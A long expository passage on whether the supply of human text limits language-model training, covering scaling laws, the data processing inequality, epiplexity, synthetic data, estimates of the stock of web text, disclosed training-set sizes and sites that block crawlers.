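A limited supply of text makes the problem worse. Suppose a kind of inference appears once in every trillion tokens, and a model needs 100 examples to learn it. A dataset of ten trillion tokens would contain only ten examples of it, but ten billion of a spelling rule that applies once in every thousand tokens. These frequencies are invented, but whenever some patterns are much rarer than others, a limited dataset will run short of examples of the rare ones first.

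Some evidence suggests that rarity still affects how well models perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding that even reasoning models are more accurate when the correct output is probable text. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

However, small late reductions in loss may bring large gains in ability. Predicting the culprit's name in the detective novel hardly affects the average loss, so reasoning could improve a good deal while the loss curve looks almost flat. The calculation with the rare inference also assumes that a model learns each pattern separately. If a legal argument, a proof and a detective story all use the same logical step, examples of one help with the others, and the model can learn much more from the same amount of text.

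Gao suggested that a training signal giving more weight to logic would also avoid the problem, although attempts to find one had failed. He noted that picking the best of n outputs adds only about log₂ n bits of selection, or 3 bits for the best of eight, yet even light selection made GPT-3 far more coherent, so a big improvement might be close. For mathematics and programming, developers have since found a suitable signal in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program grades the answer for correctness, however fluent it is, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more likely.

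### Running out of text

The most familiar argument is that developers are using up the available text. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist made this argument from the Chinchilla results, saying that data had replaced model size as the main constraint on language models. Under the Chinchilla law's published constants, the shortage of text accounts for nearly five times as much of Gopher's excess loss as the model's limited size does.

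Those constants were unreliable. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to replicate the law and reported in *Chinchilla scaling* that nostalgebraist and several academic papers had all relied on a poor fit. But Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher regardless of the constants, so more text was clearly worth having in 2022, though that doesn't show whether the world would run out of it.

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) quotes his prediction that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", referring to the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He called the limit "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuels. As The Decoder pointed out, people can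 copy files, unlike oil, so he probably meant the knowledge in the text, which copying doesn't increase.

Finding more text may not help for long. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI told Nature that ten times as much data would allow only about three more years of scaling. Training sets were more than doubling every year, and a tenfold increase is just over three doublings. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li thinks people who worry about running out of data define it too narrowly, given how much untapped information there is in health care, education and environmental science. Villalobos saw some sign that learning from one type of data helps with others, but wasn't very hopeful about relying on that.

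The scarcity argument is still current. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a 12-member expert panel's assessment of AI, published in November 2026. The panel found that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models cost too much. It expected further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning.

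The strongest reply is that whether there is enough text depends on the learner as well as the text. Sutskever himself told Patel that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He considered poor generalization the most fundamental problem with current models. If so, a better learner could get much more from the same text. But teenagers can't predict the whole internet, so their example is better evidence that little data is enough for human-level reasoning than that it is enough for full simulation.

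### What has happened to capabilities since

AI progress did not stall after Sutskever's "peak data" talk, and he didn't mean that it would. In the same talk, he predicted superintelligent machines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

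One of the three comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The paper also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

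Progress has continued in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks and topped Epoch's overall capabilities index.

These gains fit Sutskever's account of pre-training fairly well. He told Patel that, judging by what people said on Twitter, companies now spent more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, though Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training too. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools. It showed no acceleration,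 although Epoch AI had too little early data on it to be confident.

So models have become much more capable despite a limited supply of human text. That supply may still limit how well they can predict text, because a model can get better at proving theorems without getting any closer to the irreducible loss on ordinary writing.

### Where the two sides part

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much human text is left and how much models can learn from it. Sutskever pointed out that there is only one internet, while others hope that private messages and specialised records will add a lot more. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and a better learner might get more from each pass.

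Collecting more text and making extra passes over it matter less if full simulation needs vastly more text than exists. They might be enough if it needs three times as much. But if it needs a million times as much, no plausible discovery of human writing would make a difference, and the rest would have to come from models or from something other than text. Sutskever included AI-generated data among the ways forward in his 2024 talk. Better estimates of how much text exists and how much is needed won't settle whether such data can teach a model anything that its training text didn't already contain, because that is partly a dispute about principle.

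## Two arguments about whether model-generated text can add information

Suppose a developer trains a model on every usable document, and the model then writes ten times as much text as those documents contain. One argument is that a second model trained on the enlarged collection could learn nothing more about the world from the added text, because everything the first model wrote came from the original documents. The opposing argument is that no real model learns everything it could from its training text, so text that spells out what the documents imply could still teach the second model a great deal. Both arguments rely on proven theorems, and they conflict less than they seem to.

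### The data processing inequality

The mutual information between W and X, written I(W; X), is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and X is an entry about it by a diarist who reports such results correctly 90% of the time. Reading the entry reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so I(W; X) is 0.53 bits.

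Now let W be the world, X a body of human writing, and Y the text from a model that learned only from X. Y can then depend on the world only through X, and

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

This is the data processing inequality. We can prove it by counting the information X and Y together give about W in two ways. If we start with X, the total is I(W; X), because Y adds nothing once X is known. If we start with Y, the total is I(W; Y) plus whatever X adds, which can't be negative. So I(W; Y) can't be larger than I(W; X). The first count also shows that adding the generated text to the human text gives no more information about W than the human text alone.

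If a model that has read the diary wrote ten thousand accounts of the coin toss, together they would carry at most 0.53 bits of information about how the coin landed. An independent entry by a second, equally reliable diarist would raise the total to 0.74 bits.

A similar rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity. If a program f turns a string x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for some constant c. Language models usually pick their tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which is a short program. By this measure, a million generated books are hardly more complex than the training text plus the code that trained and ran the model.

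This argument assumes that Y came only from X, which is often untrue in practice. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives several examples. Someone may ask a model to write a blog post from private documents that no other model will ever have access to. OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's original training data, so GPT-3's outputs may preserve traces of books that newer models were never trained on. And if a person picks the best of 1,024 samples, the choice adds at most 10 bits of information from that person's judgement. In each case the generated text can give a new model new information, because some of it came from outside that model's training text.

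### A version aimed at language models

Hector Zenil of King's College London has made the most ambitious recent use of the inequality. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, treats language models as lossy compressors in Shannon's sense. On this view they store an imperfect summary of how often things occur in text, whereas Solomonoff induction searches for the programs that could have produced it. His theorem assumes that learning follows a fixed chain:

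1. An unknown mechanism M produces the observed data X.
2. The learner summarises X as a set of frequencies.
3. It sets its parameters from those frequencies, and the parameters determine the model's distribution Q.

If nothing else enters the chain, I(M; Q) ≤ I(M; X). The same reasoning applies to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Let P be the true distribution of text and Q_t the model after t rounds. Then I(P; Q_{t+1}) ≤ I(P; Q_t), so the model can't recover information about P that it lost in an earlier round.

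Zenil adds that the inequality is strict whenever two different datasets lead to the same model. This is slightly too strong. A learner that counts heads and ignores their order builds the same model from many different sequences of coin tosses, but it loses no information about the coin's bias, because the order is irrelevant to the bias. This exception hardly matters for language models, which almost certainly do lose some information.

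A further step concerns the loss. Let P_w be the distribution of the training text after a developer has filtered it, reweighted it or added generated text. The average loss is

H(P_w) + D(P_w ‖ Q),

where H(P_w) is the irreducible loss on that text and D is the excess loss. So minimising the loss brings the model closer to whatever text it gets, but doesn't determine which text it should have got. If a better selection improves a model, Zenil credits the person or process that made the selection. Nor does anything in the loss weight programs by 2^(−|p|), so a low loss by itself doesn't show that a model approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil grants that a network could still learn to do so.

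Zenil's pessimistic results require the share of outside data to shrink towards zero. For an idealised model that can represent any distribution exactly, he shows that if each round of training mixes in a constant share α of fresh human text, the true distribution has weight 1 − (1 − α)^t after t rounds, in addition to whatever the first model got right. With α at 10%, that is 88% after 20 rounds. He also exempts formal settings, such as games and executable code, where a program can check the answer. He doesn't extend this exemption to checks by another learned model, which may have its own faults.

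The original abstract claimed that searching for short programs would escape the data processing inequality. Zenil withdraws this claim in a later revision. He now writes that such a search creates no information, but that more computing lets it find explanations it could not reach before.

His experiments illustrate the difference. He built a catalogue of 11,250 simple rules for producing strings of bits, chose 48 of them, and gave several predictors the first 16 bits that each rule produced. He then extended a search to longer and longer rules without adding evidence, and its predictions of the next 64 bits improved. With the largest search, averaging over all the rules that fitted the evidence got 74.8% of those bits right. A small transformer trained on the same 16 bits got 54.4%, little better than guessing. The comparison favours the search because its catalogue contained the right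 rule. The test also does not support Solomonoff's weights in particular, since weighting the rules by their length scored only 65.4%.

In another test, the predictor began with 8 true bits and received one more in each of 14 rounds. When it supplied the new bits itself, its accuracy ended at 53.8%, about where it had started. When the true rule supplied them, accuracy reached 99% with randomly chosen positions and 100% when the predictor chose the positions it was least sure of. Its best guess always matched every bit it had received, even when it had supplied the new bits itself, so the match didn't reveal that its accuracy wasn't improving. The inequality implies this difference in accuracy, because only the true bits added information.

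### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the inequality but point out that it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from X, so Y couldn't help it. A real learner misses many of these conclusions, so Y may be very useful to it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a time limit T.

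Consider every program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also produce samples. From these, choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is its expected total loss on the data. A longer program is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more bits than it adds to the length. The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the expected total loss of P* on the data, and it measures what still looks random to that learner.

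A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that gives each side a probability of one half. The string "0101..." has very little of either.

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator can expand a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But if cryptographers' usual assumptions hold, no feasible test can distinguish the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, in that case, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. To a learner with realistic computing power, a deterministic program has therefore turned 256 bits into nearly a million. However, the learner learns almost nothing from them, because the epiplexity is still close to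 zero.

### A page of rules and a million games

Computation can add something that a learner can use. For example, suppose the rules of a board game fit on a page, and a program plays many games from varied starting positions, choosing each move by a long search. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from these games, because it could work out every move from the rules and the search method.

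Now give the learner a time limit that rules out the search. Suppose a game has 80 moves. A program of 30,000 bits knows only which moves are legal, and has a loss of 5 bits per move. Adding 10 million bits of patterns, such as which exchanges usually pay off, brings the loss down to 2 bits. The figures are invented, but the comparison follows the definition:

| Program | Length in bits | Length plus loss, 1,000 games | Length plus loss, 1,000,000 games |
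|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves only | 30,000 | 430,000 | 400,030,000 |
| Legal moves and patterns | 10,030,000 | 10,190,000 | 170,030,000 |

With a thousand games, describing the patterns takes more bits than it saves, and the epiplexity is 30,000 bits. Describing them starts to save more bits than it takes at roughly 42,000 games, and with a million games the epiplexity is about 10 million bits. The learner needs the extra games even though the page of rules already implied every move in them.

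*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes the same point about transcripts of games by Stockfish, the chess program. A model trained on enough of them can play fast chess fairly well without searching. The transcripts hold no information that isn't already in the rules, so the model has absorbed the results of Stockfish's computation.

### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Storing a network's parameters directly would greatly overstate how much it has learned. Their simpler method instead adds up how much worse the network predicted each batch of data when it first met it than the finished network would:

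S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(Z_i)].

Here Z_i is the i-th batch and P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3.5 million bits. If the pattern is simple and the loss makes the same drop within a thousand tokens, the area is 3,500 bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero.

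This method isn't rigorous. Its results are typically several times higher than those from a stricter method, which trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and takes two to ten times as long. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

The area also links epiplexity to the Chinchilla law. If a very large model's loss on D tokens is E + B/D^β, then the area above the final loss is

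(β/(1 − β)) × B × D^(1−β).

With β at 0.3, ten times as much text would give about five times as much structure. A fixed text gives a finite amount, however large the model, so the size of the corpus still limits what such a model can learn from it, unless someone transforms the text into a form that has more to learn.

### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues use their definitions to explain three apparent paradoxes. One is that deterministic programs can't add information, even though people learn things by running them. Their main experiment on this paradox used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

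The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens. The first row completely determines the last, so for an unlimited learner the answer holds no uncertainty at all. The models' results depended heavily on the rule:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out and the pattern has merely shifted. The loss fell quickly to its minimum, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
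- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour contains a 1. The loss made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum, and the models extracted no structure.
- Under rule 54, each cell keeps its own value, flipped if either neighbour contains a 1. The loss fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers spent more computing power. Time-bounded entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

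Rule 54 produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn to recognise them. Yet its formula is rule 30's with the cell and its left neighbour swapped, and the two rules take equally long to run. The amount of computation used to produce a text is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

Finzi and colleagues advise people who make training data to avoid transformations that are quick and simple to reverse, such as rule 15. This advice rules out some useless transformations but doesn't identify the useful ones, because pseudorandom generators also meet this standard and produce nothing worth learning.

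The researchers prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the amount they guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the data's length, far more slowly than in their estimates for natural data. The case that computation can produce a lot of useful structure therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### The same data in another order

A second paradox concerns order. In Shannon's theory, X followed by Y contains exactly as much information as Y followed by X:

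H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

Real learners find some orders much harder than others, as with the prime factors and their product. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for certain one-way functions, the harder order has higher time-bounded entropy. As the input length n grows, the difference eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log n.

They then trained models on chess games from the website Lichess in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, at least once the models had enough computing power to learn more than surface patterns.

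After further training on new tasks, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models that had seen the position first were much more accurate at judging which side had the advantage. They had learned more about the board from the rearranged games, even though rearranging them added no facts. The researchers warn that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee an improvement on any given task, and the puzzle results are an example.

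### Learning more than the generating process contains

The third paradox starts from a model's expected loss being lowest when it matches the process that produced the data, so it seems the model can't learn any skill that the process didn't use. Finzi and colleagues reply with Sutskever's example of a detective novel. Its author can choose the culprit first and never has to work backwards from the clues, but a model predicting the culprit's name does.

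An experiment tested this with rows of 32 cells that had gone through four steps of rule 30. The models had to predict the result with h of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. That growth would be expected if the models had learned to test all 2^h possible starting rows, which the program that generated the data did not do.

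In an easier version, the researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. They showed the models only part of the table. The models learned to use the visible rows and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, although the generating program never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all rows were hidden, because the models then needed both skills.

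This supports the earlier argument that a model that predicts people's text isn't limited to their abilities. It also shows that epiplexity depends on the learner as well as the data. When the researchers let a model write out the intermediate rows of rule 54, it did worse than a model that predicted the last row directly, until computing power passed a threshold. Then it suddenly did better and its epiplexity fell sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule step by step and no longer needed the patterns it had stored. The researchers expect such reversals to be rare with natural data.

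### What computation can and can't supply

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Finzi and colleagues say that computation creates information, while Zenil says that it only makes information accessible. Both would predict that a learner with limited computing power can improve without new observations, and Zenil's search through the catalogue of rules is an example.

They also agree about facts that nobody recorded. Suppose one of two brothers broke a window in 1840, never admitted it, and left no evidence either way. The best possible prediction gives each brother a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. A model could write a thousand accounts that blame the elder brother. If a successor trained on them gives him a probability of 90%, its expected loss rises to 1.74 bits, because the accounts made it more certain without adding any evidence about who broke the window.

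Generated text can, however, help a learner with facts that the corpus implies but doesn't state. Suppose a parish register gives the date of a woman's birth, a letter gives her exact age on her wedding day, and no document gives the date of the wedding. A generated page that works out the date helps only a learner that wouldn't have combined the two documents itself.

Ordinary training does seem to miss many such connections. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method in which a model learns how documents in a corpus relate to one another and uses those relations to write new documents. In tests with a three-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens, the new documents produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have produced with the same computing power. Since the new documents came from the same corpus, the gain must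 have come from making better use of that corpus.

Part of the data term in the Chinchilla law may therefore reflect questions that the text so far leaves open, which only new observations can settle. Another part may reflect structure in the text that the model failed to extract. Generated text can help with the second part, but we can't tell from the law how large that part is.

Researchers still disagree about how far training on the loss alone can go. Zenil thinks lasting self-improvement needs an explicit search for mechanisms, with independent evidence to test them. Finzi and colleagues have shown that ordinary networks trained on the loss can acquire skills that the generating process lacked, which is evidence against a strict version of his view. But their automata and chess games follow exact rules, so every example in the training data was correct. Epiplexity measures structure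 whether or not it is true of the world, so a long, consistent chronicle of an imaginary kingdom could have plenty of it.

### A worse model of the text and a better model of the world

Vladimir Nesov made a related point in the discussion of DragonGod's forecast. He asked what kind of reflection could make a language model describe the world more accurately, using only what it had already learned. Retraining the model on text it had generated was an obvious candidate. Nesov thought this would probably make it worse at modeling the original training text, and that it could be an improvement only by some other standard, such as how accurately it describes the world.

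Suppose that 30% of the web pages that discuss whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon say that they can. A model that predicts those pages well gives the claim a probability of 30%, and its average loss on that point is 0.88 bits. The model then writes many passages that compare the width of the wall with the distance to the Moon and conclude that nobody could see it. After retraining on them, it gives the claim a probability of 5%. Its loss on the original pages rises to 1.35 bits, although its probability for the claim is now closer to the truth.

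A developer can't tell from the training loss whether such a change is an improvement, because the loss on the original pages could have risen just as much if the generated passages had repeated the myth. Nesov said that machine learning had no way to specify the other standard, but he thought the abilities a model had learned from human language might be enough to generate suitable text. A developer could also label the generated passages, so that the model could use their conclusions when it answers questions and still predict the myth on an ordinary web page.

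## How much human text exists and how much of it models already use

How soon developers will need generated text depends on how much human writing they have left. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI revised heavily in 2024. In the revision, they estimated the usable stock of public text at the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that the largest training runs would need all of it by about 2028. The largest datasets that developers have disclosed since then contain between 30 and 36 trillion tokens. These sizes aren't directly comparable with the 300 trillion, which includes the gain from training on the same text several times.

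### Counting the text on the web

Nobody can count the web's pages directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages that contain it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. Google's search tool for programmers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary website does for the same words, so the choice between them alone could change the estimate by a factor of two.

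They took the amount of text per page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that formats it, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median for the indexed web is a little higher, at 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues ran the calculation many times, drawing each input from a range of values. The difference is probably because some of those ranges extend further above the central estimate than below it.

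Common Crawl has about 75 billion distinct web addresses, or 130 trillion tokens by the same arithmetic. Epoch AI says elsewhere that the archive holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. That figure probably includes repeated copies of the same pages, since Common Crawl has saved more than 250 billion pages.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, from how much people upload. Statistics from the big platforms suggested that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The researchers scaled this amount by the number of internet users in each year and added up the yearly totals.

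| Pool | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The last two rows assume that an image, or a second of video, is equivalent to about 30 tokens of text. This number is a compromise between an estimate that an image carries as much information as three tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image models typically use to represent one. The video figure also assumes ten years of YouTube uploads at about a trillion seconds a year, and that YouTube holds 7% of all video. Multiplying these inputs gives about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times the published figure, so the row is best treated as a guess at the order of magnitude. Astronomy and genomics produce perhaps a thousand times more data than any pool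 in the table, but the data are very repetitive, and it isn't clear that they would help a model predict text.

The stock of human text grows slowly. Google's index hasn't clearly grown in a decade, the number of internet users rises by 2% to 4% a year, and between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year. They also considered paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, roughly as much as Common Crawl holds, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

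### From raw text to usable text

Developers throw away most of the text they collect from the web because bad pages make models worse. Drawing on experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. In one of those experiments, researchers got the best results after discarding about 90% of a sample of Common Crawl, and adding the rejected text back didn't help.

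Villalobos and colleagues then accounted for training on the same text more than once. Experiments suggested that this repetition could help as much as having 3 to 15 times more text. Reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of passes, so they capped the gain at a factor of 5.

As a rough check, keeping 20% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Training on those tokens repeatedly triples their value, for an effective stock of about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the effective stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

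The first version of the paper, in 2022, forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers and half from the web. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training text than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Most of the increase therefore came from making better use of text that developers already knew about. The estimate depends partly on current methods, so it could rise again.

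### The forecast

Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, slightly more than the effective stock of human text.

Their second projection started from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results recommend about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the total number of operations, then C = 6ND and D = 20N, so

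D = √(20C/6).

A training run with 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens, and they expected developers to reach that scale in 2028. They gave the two projections equal weight. Their median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Those dates assume that developers balance model size and text as the Chinchilla results recommend, but many train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter. At five times the recommended ratio, a given amount of computing uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the stock runs out in 2027. At 100 times the recommended ratio, Epoch AI projected that it would run out in 2025.

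If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the 16-fold difference between the top and bottom of the interval for the indexed web changes the date by only just over three years. Whether demand would keep growing at that rate was more uncertain, and two more years of data on it are now available.

### What developers have disclosed since

The trend implies growth from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI has since published a higher growth rate for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year, which would imply about 137 trillion in 2026. The dataset sizes developers have disclosed are well below both figures.

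DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained V4-Pro, the larger version of V3's successor, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) reported 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of pre-training and another 3.55 trillion in a later phase focused on mathematics, science and code. *LongCat-2.0*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reported more than 35 trillion.

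| Model | Released | Training tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 (Meta; includes images) | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | more than 35 |

DeepSeek's total grew about 1.8-fold a year between V3 and V4. The highest figure in the table hasn't risen since Qwen3, which was above the 2.4-fold trend when it came out. On this evidence, demand for text has fallen behind the forecast.

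One possible exception is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and Epoch AI lists at 150 trillion training tokens. Dividing an estimate of the computing power used by the number of parameters active at each step gives about the same figure, so it is probably an inference and not something OpenAI disclosed. If it is right, OpenAI either repeated its text many times or used a great deal of generated text, since the indexed web has only roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text.

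The plateau at 30 to 36 trillion tokens could mean that good text is getting harder to find. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens is usable, the archive can supply 13 to 52 trillion, and the disclosed totals are near the middle of that range. Developers may already have used most of the text that is easy to get. But these datasets also include books and code from other sources, so the match is weak evidence. Moving computing power to reinforcement learning would also slow dataset growth, even if text were plentiful.

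Most of these totals count all the tokens processed in training, which outnumber the distinct tokens if training makes more than one pass through the data. Our World in Data's chart *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which draws on Epoch AI's figures, is meant to count each example only once, but developers often publish just the total processed. DeepSeek publishes both numbers. Its corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens and it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so training went through the corpus about once, though some documents may appear in it more than once.

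Some models also train on text written by models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens of mixed web and synthetic text. Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove any that had got into its sources. Its 30 trillion tokens are therefore probably the best public evidence of how much human text has gone into a single model.

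That is a little under a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text on the indexed web. If DeepSeek's datasets kept growing 1.8-fold a year, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in early 2028 and the effective stock of 300 trillion in about 2030. Two models are hardly enough to establish a trend, but these dates are within the forecast's range.

A bigger problem in checking the forecast is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their datasets. Epoch AI's list has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. It gives 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, but Villalobos and colleagues had inferred about 13 trillion from the computing power that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were thought to have used. The largest training runs may well have used more text than any in the table. Even companies that publish totals say little about which text they used. DeepSeek, for example,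 named no datasets or licensed sources for V4, according to The Decoder.

No newer estimate of the stock of human text seems to be as broad as the 2024 one, which Epoch AI was still posting in May 2026. Recent research has mostly measured factors that affect how much of that text developers can use.

### Private messages and closed platforms

Much of what people write online never reaches a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. To get a total for all such platforms, they divided each one's text by its share of web traffic, did the same for Reddit as a check, and averaged the results. This gave 760 trillion tokens, but the individual results ranged from 140 trillion for Reddit to 3,000 trillion for Facebook, so the average could easily be several times too high or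 too low.

Private messages probably add at least as much. In 2020, Meta's apps carried about 100 billion messages a day. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. Their assumption may be too low, because messages in their source averaged 5.66 words. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 7 tokens per message, or nearly 260 trillion a year. They also estimated that email adds 625 trillion tokens a year, assuming that a tenth of emails are unique and that those average 50 words.

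Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using everything on the closed platforms and messaging apps would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and make it last about a year and a half longer. They didn't expect this to happen. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and would probably face legal challenges. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training text than web pages. Competing companies each control part of the total, so no single developer could use it all.

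### Sites that block crawlers

Some public text is becoming harder to collect. A website can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may copy. Compliance is voluntary, but studies in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. *terms.txt* (2026) describes an audit of several large training corpora, which found that almost no sites restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in these corpora and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service separately restricted the use of 45% of C4, a widely used corpus.

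*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's.

News publishers block crawlers much more often than shops do, and reliable publishers block them more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that in May 2025, 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites. In the sample for *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% of publishers had blocked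 an OpenAI crawler at some point since mid-2023.

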